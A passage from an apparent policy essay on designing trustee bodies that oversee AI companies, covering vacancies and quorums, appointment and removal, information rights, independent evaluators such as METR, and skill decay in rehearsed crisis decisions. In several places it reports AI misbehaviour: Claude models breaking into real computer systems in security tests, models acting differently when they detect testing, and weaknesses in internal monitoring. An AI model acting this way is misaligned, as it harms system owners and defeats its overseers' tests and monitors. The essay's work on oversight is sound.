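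Suppose vacancies cluster because the appointers cooperate three-quarters of the time and are deadlocked the rest. Each seat is filled 90 percent of the time during cooperation and 10 percent of the time during deadlock. The average is still 70 percent, but a quorum now exists only about 75 percent of the time, and almost never during a deadlock. If the dispute that causes the deadlock is also the one in which the overseer ought to step in, even 75 percent overstates the chance of a quorum when one is needed.

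An appointer who wants to disable the body without seeming to abandon it can do worse damage. If the body has five members half the time and two members the other half, an average of 70 percent of its seats are again filled, but it has a quorum only half the time.

### Who appoints the members

An organisation that chooses its own overseers can fill seats quickly and knows who understands the field. But it will tend to choose people it finds agreeable, and members who want another term have a reason to stay agreeable. Outside appointers, such as a government, a court or a professional association, make members less dependent on the organisation. However, they may know little about the work, and they bring their own disputes to the appointments.

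Existing members can also choose their successors. Anthropic picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees in office are to elect later ones. This protects the body from the company and politicians, but weak members can keep choosing people like themselves, and if every seat becomes empty, no one is left to appoint new members.

Dividing the seats among several appointers is usually safer, provided none of them controls enough seats to block a quorum. If a body has five seats and a quorum of three, an appointer who controls three seats can stop it from meeting by leaving them empty, but one who controls two cannot.

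Rules on party balance are a weaker protection than they seem, because a cap on members from one party stops a president from filling every seat with allies but does not require him to nominate anyone else. The law allows no more than five members of the US Postal Service's board to come from one party. Heckman and Wagner (2026) reported in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* that the Trump administration had nominated only Republicans by July 2026.

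### Terms and removal

Long terms make members more independent, because a member with years left to serve has less need to please whoever controls reappointment. A long, non-renewable term helps more. Long terms also reduce vacancies. If finding each replacement takes two and a half years, three-year terms keep each seat filled 55 percent of the time, and a five-seat body has its quorum of three only 58 percent of the time. With six-year terms the chance of a quorum is 84 percent, and with ten-year terms it is 94 percent.

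The drawback of long terms is that a member who joins with current knowledge of AI may be out of date well before a six-year term ends. Short terms bring in fresher knowledge, but they create more vacancies and more members hoping for reappointment.

Staggered terms end at different times. If five six-year terms are evenly spaced, one ends about every 14 months, so a hostile appointer who must wait for terms to end needs more than two years to replace three members. If all five terms end on the same day, one missed round of appointments leaves every seat empty.

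None of this helps much if the appointer can dismiss members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the president can now probably do this to the members of dozens of US agencies. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the removal protections of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that a day later the Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board.

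Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority at these agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that a quorum rule would give the Senate some leverage, since it could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm members. That may be welcome for an agency that might do too much, but the worry with an overseer is usually that it will do nothing, and a quorum rule gives its opponents an easy way to keep it from acting.

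*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials, so a private trust can still limit removal in its founding documents. Those documents should allow removal only for misconduct or incapacity, and give the decision to someone other than the organisation being overseen. They should also keep the member in office, or seat a substitute, until that decision is final. The privacy board's members did not have that protection once the appeals court intervened.

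### Pay, time and staff

A member who depends on the salary has something to lose by causing trouble. LeBlanc and Felten did not depend on theirs, and told the court that they were due no back pay because they earned more from other work than from their part-time seats. But other work takes time and can bring conflicts of interest, particularly in a field where the best-paid work is at the companies under oversight. Paying members for the hours they work, at a rate set by someone other than the overseen organisation, avoids part of the problem.

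Part-time members know only what they have had time to find out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, expertise helps by making it easier to learn what a project is worth. But experts often come from the industry they oversee and share its outlook, which gives them less reason to check. If the agent is informed nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), the benefit of a little more checking, *(1 − αe)B*, is 0.55*B* for an outsider whose interests agree with the agent's only halfway (*α* = 0.5), but 0.19*B* for an insider whose interests agree almost entirely (*α* = 0.9). Expertise therefore has to make checking much easier for the insider to make up for the weaker motive.

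Permanent staff can do much of the checking and preserve what the body has learned as members come and go. They should answer to the members, since staff on loan from the overseen organisation will eventually want to return to it and may be reluctant to criticise it.

### Ways to bridge a vacancy

The table applies four remedies to a five-seat body with six-year terms, where finding a replacement takes two and a half years. It assumes that vacancies are independent, so the results are best used to compare the remedies.

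| Arrangement | Share of time each seat is occupied | Share of time a quorum exists |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71% | 84% |
| Members may stay one extra year | 82% | 96% |
| A named alternate covers half of each vacancy | 85% | 97% |
| Another appointer fills the seat after six months | 92% | over 99% |
| The quorum falls from three to two | 71% | 97% |

The simplest way to keep seats filled when terms end is to let members stay until someone replaces them, which the privacy board allows for up to one year. But members who stay on this way depend on the appointer, who can end their service at any time by naming a successor. It also doesn't help when the appointer dismisses a member.

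Alternates named in advance can fill the seat of a member who is dismissed or dies suddenly, if the appointer cannot dismiss the alternates too. They need the same briefings, security clearances and conflict-of-interest checks as full members. Otherwise the body regains its quorum with a member who is uninformed about the matter.

Of the four options in the table, a deadline after which someone else appoints does best because it is the only one that deals with the delay. The second appointer should have no stake in the dispute that caused the delay. A retired judge or the head of a scientific academy could fill this role, as long as that person has agreed in advance and keeps a list of candidates.

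Cutting the quorum is free and works immediately, but it gives power to a small and possibly unrepresentative group. An organisation that knows which two members are friendly has a reason to want the other three gone. A sensible compromise is to let two members use only the milder powers, such as demanding documents or ordering a short delay. The members should write that rule while they still have a quorum, as the privacy board did in 2024.

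Most bodies would benefit from both an extra year, to allow for ordinary delays, and a deadline, in case an appointer delays on purpose.

### Whether knowledgeable members oversee better

The evidence comes mostly from companies, and banks are the most useful case because their directors faced a rare crisis in 2008. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, scored the education, financial experience and management experience of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. Banks whose boards scored lower tended to lose more in the crisis. Boards of publicly owned banks scored worse than those of private ones, but public banks also differed in other ways that could explain their losses.

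In the United States, by contrast, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and lost more value during it. One explanation is that the experts understood the risks and supported them, because shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet while creditors and taxpayers bear part of the losses.

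Both studies are correlational, and banks that planned to take more risk may have sought out expert directors. Still, the two results are compatible if knowledge makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they already have. A trustee body should therefore settle whom its members serve and what they own before considering their qualifications. An AI expert who owns shares in the company may argue for a dangerous release more effectively than a layman would.

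### What members must know about AI

An overseer of an AI company can hire people to test a model, probe its security, read contracts or go to court, but its own members have to recognize when that help is needed. They need to understand enough to see that a danger might exist and to choose between advisers who disagree.

Suppose a model fails to complete a dangerous biology task in testing. One adviser calls the model safe, while another says the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. The members have to know that a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, but they don't have to be able to rerun the test themselves. They should also know which decisions they can reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded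 its weights, the numbers that make the model work.

At least two members should have this knowledge. If only one does, the others will tend to defer to that person, who then effectively decides every technical question. A second expert also makes it less likely that a vacancy leaves the body with none. If each seat is filled 70 percent of the time, a body with one expert seat has no expert 30 percent of the time, while a body with two has none 9 percent of the time. The other seats can go to people who have run an organisation in a crisis, or who know company law well enough to tell whether a dismissal would withstand a legal challenge.

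Recent experience inside an AI company is valuable, because someone who has worked on a release knows where bad news gets softened before it reaches senior managers. But people with that experience often own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one again. An oversight body can require them to sell the shares and to wait before taking another job in the industry, though each condition shrinks the pool of candidates. Requiring a long gap between leaving a company and joining the body would be a mistake, because new members' knowledge would be out of date.

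A more practical arrangement is to give members long terms and buy current knowledge through staff and outside specialists on shorter contracts. The body should sign those contracts and arrange any security clearances in quiet years, because finding an expert with no ties to the company could take weeks in a crisis. It also needs a budget it can spend without the company's approval, since otherwise the company can reject the specialist most likely to find a problem.

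## Getting information that the overseen organisation does not control

Overseers who know the subject, serve long terms and control their own budget can still miss a crisis if nobody tells them about it. In quiet years, most of what they learn comes from the organisation they oversee, whose managers choose what to put in a briefing and when to send it.

### How routine contact keeps an office informed

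Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that a British monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. None of them lets the monarch decide anything. But ministers cannot consult her about a plan without describing it, so the right to be consulted is also an *information right*, an enforceable entitlement to receive certain facts, or to ask and get an answer. Bagehot wrote that the Queen could complain if she did not hear of every great act of her ministry "while it is still possible that it may not be done."

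Queen Victoria had already needed to enforce this against her foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, who sent out dispatches without showing them to her. In 1850 she set out in writing what she required of him and warned that she might dismiss him. The next year he privately expressed approval of Louis-Napoleon's coup in France without consulting her or the cabinet. She found out because the British ambassador in Paris reported it, and the prime minister removed Palmerston. Her written terms would have been little use without that second source of information.

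Bagehot thought that regular contact also gave a monarch an advantage over ministers that grew with time. A monarch who has read state papers for twenty years can ask a new minister what happened when somebody last tried the same thing, though Bagehot doubted that most hereditary monarchs would work hard enough to gain this advantage. A trustee with a long term can build up the same memory. She will also notice when a figure that used to appear every month has disappeared.

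Routine contact has two weaknesses. It builds trust, and in Aghion and Tirole's model a principal who trusts her agent checks less. It also depends on goodwill, which tends to run out when a dispute begins. Twomey explains that in the New Zealand dispute of 1877 the premier, Sir George Grey, withheld the legal advice that authorised the governor to sign a land bill, and gave way only when the governor held up the spending bill, a form of leverage that few trustee bodies can match.

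### Why managers tell a strict board less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent keeps quiet if a well-informed principal would overrule him. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, also includes a reason for the agent to talk. In this model, a company's board both advises the manager and monitors him. The manager first decides whether to share what he knows about a project. The board then decides how closely to monitor him, and closer monitoring makes it more likely that the board will take over the decision. If he keeps control, he benefits from the board's advice, which is better if the board knows the facts.

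A simplified version shows how he chooses. Let *A* be the value to him of informed advice, and *K* what he loses if the board overrules him. The board overrules him with probability *m₁* if he has shared his information and *m₀* if he has not. Normally *m₁* is larger, because an informed board can see what to object to. Sharing is worth *(1 − m₁)A − m₁K* to him and silence is worth *−m₀K*, so he shares when

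*(1 − m₁)A > (m₁ − m₀)K*.

The left side is the advice he can expect to use, and the right side is the extra risk he takes by talking. Suppose *A* is 10 and *K* is 30. A lenient board overrules him 10 percent of the time if it is uninformed and 20 percent if it is informed. The left side is then 8 and the right side is 3, so he shares what he knows. A strict board overrules him 20 percent of the time if it is uninformed and 60 percent if it is informed. The left side is then 4 and the right side is 12, so he says nothing. Both boards therefore overrule him 20 percent of the time, but the strict board does so without knowing the facts.

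Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management. They also consider dividing the work between two boards, so that a manager can ask one for advice without informing the other.

A friendly board is a poor solution for a body meant to intervene against management, and many such bodies have little advice to offer. As *A* falls towards zero, the manager gains nothing by sharing information and will volunteer only what does not make him more likely to be overruled. Bagehot's monarch was better placed because her experience made her advice worth having and she almost never overruled anyone.

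Under compulsory disclosure, the manager faces a penalty *F* if he is caught withholding information. If the chance of being caught is *d*, his expected penalty for withholding is *dF*. With the strict board, he shares only if *dF* is more than 8, so a penalty of 40 is enough if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If nobody outside management can detect an omission, *d* is zero and no penalty will work.

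Information from outsiders helps even when the law compels no disclosure. Suppose employees and outside testers tell the strict board enough that it would overrule the manager 50 percent of the time even if he told it nothing. Talking now raises his risk of being overruled by only 10 percentage points, so he compares 4 with 3 and shares what he knows. An overseer with good outside sources should therefore get better official briefings too, although this prediction comes from a simple model with invented numbers.

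### Briefings, notice and interviews

Regular briefings show what managers think is important and how their account changes over the years. But managers can keep an overseer uninformed without lying, by summarising, by burying one bad figure among two hundred good ones, or by sending the papers the night before a meeting. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models drew on a staff survey about whether a model could automate research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was small, but an overseer who sees only summaries has little chance of catching even large ones. The overseer should choose the figures it wants, get them in the same form each time, and have access to the records behind them.

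Periodic reports are too slow for some news. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters had been off for eleven months. An overseer needs to hear within days when someone switches off a safeguard, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Advance notice lets the overseer object before the organisation commits itself, but the organisation can avoid giving notice by calling the event something else. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2007, it agreed to a five-person special committee to protect the paper's editorial independence. The owners needed the committee's approval to appoint or remove the managing editor, who ran the news pages. In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, agreed to resign,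 saying the new owners should have an editor of their choosing. The committee learned of this only after he had agreed. It complained that the company should have told it sooner, but it did not get him back, and the next month it approved the paper's publisher, Robert Thomson, as his successor.

The committee could veto dismissals, but the editor was never formally dismissed. Its right to information began only with a formal proposal to remove him, and the decision was made in private talks about his leaving. A better clause would have required notice to the committee as soon as such talks began and delayed any resignation until the committee had spoken to the editor alone. The editor could have called the committee himself, but an editor has reasons not to do so while negotiating the terms of his departure.

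Overseers of AI companies have had the same trouble getting notice. A former OpenAI director has said that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released in 2022. When Anthropic set up its trust, it said the trustees would get notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, though a risky release might not count as such an action.

The right to question staff lets an overseer hear from people who have not rehearsed the official account. Much depends on who picks the interviewees. If one employee in ten knows of a problem and would mention it when asked, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen employees have a 79 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. If the company picks the fifteen, the chance could be close to zero. Managers can also sit in on the interviews, send a lawyer, or insist on written answers that several people have edited. Written answers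 are still useful for technical detail and leave a record the overseer can check later. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Interviews reach only the people the overseer thinks to ask. Protected reporting lets employees come forward on their own, with a promise that they won't be punished. It is the best way to learn of something that managers are hiding, but managers can make it less effective by limiting how many people know. Suppose each employee who knows of a danger has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The overseer then has a 64 percent chance of hearing about it if 20 people know, but only a 19 percent chance if four do. Raising each person's chance of reporting to 15 percent raises the figure for four people to 48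 percent. Real employees watch what happens to each other, so one act of retaliation could silence all of them.

The reporting channel should run to the overseer or its lawyer and bypass the company's own legal department. Employees' contracts need to state that confidentiality clauses do not apply to the channel. Severance agreements need to state this too, since people who have just left often know the most. An empty inbox may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody knows the address, and an anonymous staff survey can help to tell which.

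### Independent legal advice

An overseer about to use a power for the first time needs legal advice on what the power covers. In ordinary times, the government's lawyers provide this advice to a governor-general. In Australia, for example, the attorney-general certifies that there is no legal obstacle when a bill arrives for assent. This arrangement fails when the governor-general is in dispute with the government.

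Australian governors used to ask judges for advice. According to Twomey, the governor of New South Wales was following standard practice when he consulted the chief justice about Jack Lang's request for a secret dissolution in 1927. The practice mostly ended after 1975, when the chief justice of the High Court, Sir Garfield Barwick, advised the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, before Kerr dismissed the government. Critics attacked Barwick for years, and later attacked another High Court judge, Sir Anthony Mason, for his part. Most Australian judges, state or federal, now refuse to advise on such matters. Twomey understands that they still talk informally with governors about general principles, but that they "disappear very quickly when a crisis is in play".

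Australian judges have reasons besides bad memories of 1975 for declining to advise the governor-general. The courts have since developed stricter rules about what a judge may do outside court, and a dispute over a reserve power is now more likely to come before the judges themselves. A judge who had privately advised the governor-general could hardly hear that case. Canadian judges are still willing to advise, and Twomey describes them as much more relaxed about it. The two countries have similar constitutions, so much of the difference seems to come from Australia's experience of the 1975 crisis.

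Judges who refuse to advise a governor protect the courts, but they leave the governor to find a lawyer during a crisis. In 1987 the governor of Queensland had a legal opinion on whether to grant the premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, an election. Lawyers had prepared it at the request of the National Party, the premier's own party, which was turning against him, and it supported refusing him. The opinion may well have been right, but a governor who relied on it would have been taking advice from one side's lawyers.

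A trustee body can get independent legal advice by hiring its own lawyer in a quiet year. The lawyer should do no work for the overseen organisation and write an opinion on each power before anyone needs to use it. The organisation can obstruct this advice by controlling the legal budget, withholding documents the lawyer needs, or hiring every local specialist firm so that each has a conflict of interest.

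### When the overseer knows and the public does not

An overseer can receive information and not pass it on. Between March 2020 and May 2021, Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, acquired powers over five departments besides his own: health, finance, industry, the Treasury and home affairs. The governor-general, David Hurley, signed the documents on Morrison's advice. Neither man announced the change, and several of the ministers in charge of those departments did not know that Morrison shared their powers. The public found out in August 2022, after he had lost office.

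The new government asked Virginia Bell, a retired High Court judge, to investigate. She reported in November 2022 that the secrecy, once it became known, was "corrosive of trust in government". Most of the appointments had not been needed. Morrison made only one decision with the extra powers, which was to block an offshore gas project. Bell did not blame Hurley, because he had to act on the prime minister's advice and publication was the government's responsibility. She recommended a law requiring the government to publish such appointments, and parliament later passed one.

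Bell seems right about Hurley's legal position, but Hurley could still have asked when the appointments would be announced. His office said he had no reason to expect them to stay secret, which is a fair answer for March 2020. But by April 2021, when Morrison wanted a third department, the first two appointments had gone unannounced for a year, and a member of Hurley's staff could have found this out in an afternoon. A right to be consulted includes the chance to ask about an announcement, and to ask again if nothing happens. In 1983, Sir Ninian Stephen sent a prime minister back for fuller advice without refusing him anything.

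An overseer should therefore keep a list of what the organisation has told it but not yet told the people affected, and go through the list at every meeting. The overseer also needs advance permission to tell someone else, such as a regulator, if the organisation will not. Without that permission, a trustee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may know about a danger and be unable to do anything except resign.

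### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, so they do not have to take the company's word for what it can do. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it also relied on its own tests of the model and saw no public sign that the model had automated a major field.

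Evaluators also help when managers do not know the truth themselves, a possibility that Adams and Ferreira's model leaves out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had examined anything, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It came across the set because it had to collect transcripts to give to METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

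A company can hamper an evaluator by limiting what it sees or may publish, and these terms have varied between reviews. For a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write out while working on a problem.

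The October review had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The *Risk Report*, published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as low, up from very low in the February report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. After Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes to the review's wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

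The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The withheld material included specific weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors models at work inside the company, which it sensibly wanted to keep out of search engines and future models' training data. But the examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have got too good an impression of it.

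Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

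An overseer should treat a conclusion like this as temporary. If a model is safe because it is limited, the reassurance lasts only until a less limited model arrives, which may be soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

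METR had far better access for that assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

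Evidence missing from a public report can affect the verdict. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The two statements are consistent, but they would give a trustee different ideas of how close the company was to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

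Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an earlier METR investigation, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, she argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She also doubts that "verifying" a company's safety claims means much yet, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Anthropic replies in effect that some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. Both have a point, and there may be no good way to give the general public all the evidence. A trustee body, however, can read it all in confidence. The evaluator should report to the trustees directly, and the company should have no power to redact what they see.

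### A minimum information schedule

The schedule below is for a part-time body, with a small staff, that oversees an AI company. The intervals are matters of judgment and would need to be shorter for a company that releases a model every month.

| What | From whom | How often | How the overseer verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of figures on test results, safeguards, security and computing power used | Management | Monthly | Its staff check a random sample against the original records |
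| Notice of major releases, large training runs, weaker safeguards, and talks about the departure of senior safety staff | Chief executive | At least 14 days ahead | It compares the notices with what the company later did |
| Serious incidents, including any safeguard found switched off | Head of safety, to the overseer and management at the same time | Within 48 hours | An evaluator searches the logs for incidents the company missed |
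| Private interviews | Eight employees drawn at random, and anyone who asks | Quarterly | It compares their answers with the briefings |
| Employees' reports of danger or concealment | An outside lawyer who runs the channel | At once if serious, otherwise quarterly, even if there are none | An anonymous survey asks whether staff know of the channel and trust it |
| Tests of models and safeguards, without redactions | Evaluators whom the overseer chooses and pays | Before each major release, and at least twice a year | A second evaluator repeats part of the work, and each lists what it could not see |
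| An opinion on what each power allows | The overseer's own lawyer | Yearly, and after any change to the company's charter | A second lawyer argues the opposite case |

If the budget covers only part of this, it should go first to the incident notices, employee channel and outside tests, because they are the hardest to replace once a dispute has started. The monthly figures are cheap but come entirely from management.

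The schedule belongs in the company's charter or in a contract that the overseer can enforce, and it should say what happens when an item does not arrive. A missing item could trigger a meeting of the overseer within a week and a pause on any release that the item concerns, which would give managers a reason to deliver on time. Once a year the overseer should publish a list of what it asked for and did not get, in general terms where the details are confidential.

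## Practising decisions that almost never have to be made

An oversight body with no vacancies and good information can still decide badly if its members have never made this kind of decision together. A trustee who may have to stop a product launch once in twenty years cannot learn on the job, so exercises have to take the place of experience. Their value depends on how quickly people lose the skills they practised and on whether anyone fixes the weaknesses the exercises reveal.

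### How fast skills fade

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and three colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill loss, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. In each case researchers had trained people, tested them, left them without practice for a while and tested them again. Arthur's team expressed the loss in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation means that the average person does about as well after the break as someone at the 16th percentile did straight after training.

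Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the breakdown for 178 of those results.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
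| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Longer gaps went with larger losses overall, but not consistently. People who had been idle for one to three months lost less than people who had been idle for two weeks, presumably because the results for each gap length cover different tasks. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, which are the ones an overseer cares about.

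Performance declined more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). The mental figure may overstate the decline for trustees, whose work is all mental, because the tasks included memorising nonsense syllables.

Tatel's meta-analysis draws on 457 sources and covers only skills that involve movement. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months without practice. What people learn in workplace training may last longer. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, puts the average loss at 0.38 and finds no clear linear link between the loss and the time without practice.

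Doctors who may have to perform a rare emergency procedure are in a position closer to an overseer's. When a patient cannot breathe and doctors cannot get a tube down the throat, they have to cut an opening in the front of the neck. Most emergency doctors seldom get to learn this on a patient. Loke, Rogers and Salzman (2026), in *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy*, tested 56 trainee doctors on a dummy, using a 27-step checklist with a pass mark of 26. Nobody passed at first. After a 12-minute video and half an hour of individual practice, 33 passed, and the other 23 passed after another half hour. Five months later, 40 of the 56 could still do it.

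Neither seniority nor earlier test scores predicted who would still pass. If the same is true of trustees, a chair would have to test every member to find out who needs a refresher. The doctors also practised on a dummy that did not bleed, which made the task easier than it would be in a hospital.

### Whether groups forget in the same way

Nearly all of this research tested individuals. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of emergency doctors and deliberately left out teamwork and decision-making. One of the 37 did use a team performance scale to assess 107 doctors who had trained in reviving children. Their performance had declined six months after training, and the benefit was gone by four years.

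Arthur had doubts about applying the early findings to real jobs. *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) points out that most earlier studies used simple tasks and short gaps. The researchers trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval command and tested them again after eight weeks without practice. People whose training had been spread out kept more of the skill than people who had crammed. Watching videos of good and bad play during the gap helped people adapt to new situations. The simulation is more like a trustee's work than the simple tasks were, but each person played alone.

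The mechanical parts of a trustee's job, such as joining a secure call, counting a quorum or finding the right clause, resemble the procedures in these studies, and members probably forget them within months. The ability to weigh evidence and stand up to a confident chief executive may last longer, because many trustees do something similar in their other work. A board also loses skills when the members who practised them leave. There is no good basis for quantifying these effects.

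Research on pilots suggests that a group should practise responding to the same emergency in different forms. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which Steve Casner of NASA and two colleagues put 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training. They often struggled or made serious mistakes when the same emergencies took an unfamiliar form. They knew what to do but had trouble recognising when to do it. A board that rehearses the same failed safety test every year could have the same trouble.

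Exercises raise people's knowledge and confidence and reveal gaps in plans, but it is harder to show that they improve what organisations do in a real crisis. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, describe research on that question as underdeveloped. Finding the gaps may be more valuable than the gains in knowledge and confidence, but only if someone then closes them.

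### Three warnings that came before the crisis

In 2004 the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, rehearsed a bank failure. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) says they found gaps in the law. According to Bdaily (2009), the gaps were in depositor protection, and the Treasury did not make closing them a priority.

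Three years later Northern Rock, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, ran out of ways to borrow. On 14 September 2007 it announced that the Bank of England was supporting it, and customers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) shows how few options the Treasury had. UK law treated a failed bank like any other failed company, so in an insolvency depositors would have waited months for their savings. If the bank had been wound down instead, its staff, who closed accounts by hand, would have needed up to 12 weeks to repay everyone and would have made mistakes in about a quarter of cases. No law let ministers nationalise the bank, and none had been drafted. The Treasury had to guarantee the deposits, and Parliament did not pass a nationalisation law until February 2008.

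The chairman of the committee of MPs that examined the affair said that "nothing much was done" after 2004, according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*. The Treasury's defence is that the work was not a priority in the circumstances of the time, and by 2004 Britain had not had a serious bank run for many years. But preparation was cheap compared with a failure. The Treasury later estimated that an insolvency could have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. Suppose a small team could have drafted the missing law for £1 million, and that having it ready would have saved a tenth of the lower figure. The work would have been worth doing if the chance of such a failure was above 0.5 percent.

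The Treasury learned from the real crisis. The National Audit Office (2009) found in a second report that by early 2008 the authorities had identified the banks most at risk and drawn up outline plans for individual institutions. The 2004 exercise had shown the need for this work, but the authorities did it only after a bank run.

In October 2016 about 950 people from the UK government, the health service and local bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had dealt with only eight of them by June 2020. Some of the work had stopped because officials moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

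In the Inquiry's July 2024 report on preparedness, its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" because planners had concentrated on influenza and on coping with mass illness, and had given too little thought to stopping the spread. Yet officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016, in a smaller exercise called Alice, and had seen the need for a plan to quarantine people who had been in contact with the sick. Like the pilots, the country had thoroughly practised for a different form of the emergency from the one it faced.

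The US government had less time to act on its warning. From January to August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that simulated an influenza virus spreading from China and killing 586,000 Americans. A draft report from October 2019 described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and a shortage of protective equipment that domestic factories could not make up. The first American Covid-19 case was confirmed three months later. Nobody could have rebuilt a supply chain in that time, but the government could have decided which agency was in charge. The British authorities had about three years after each of their warnings, which makes their inaction harder to excuse.

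Britain held another large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in 2025. Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* records a peer telling the House of Lords that local emergency planners now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

### The War Book and the plan for Credit Suisse

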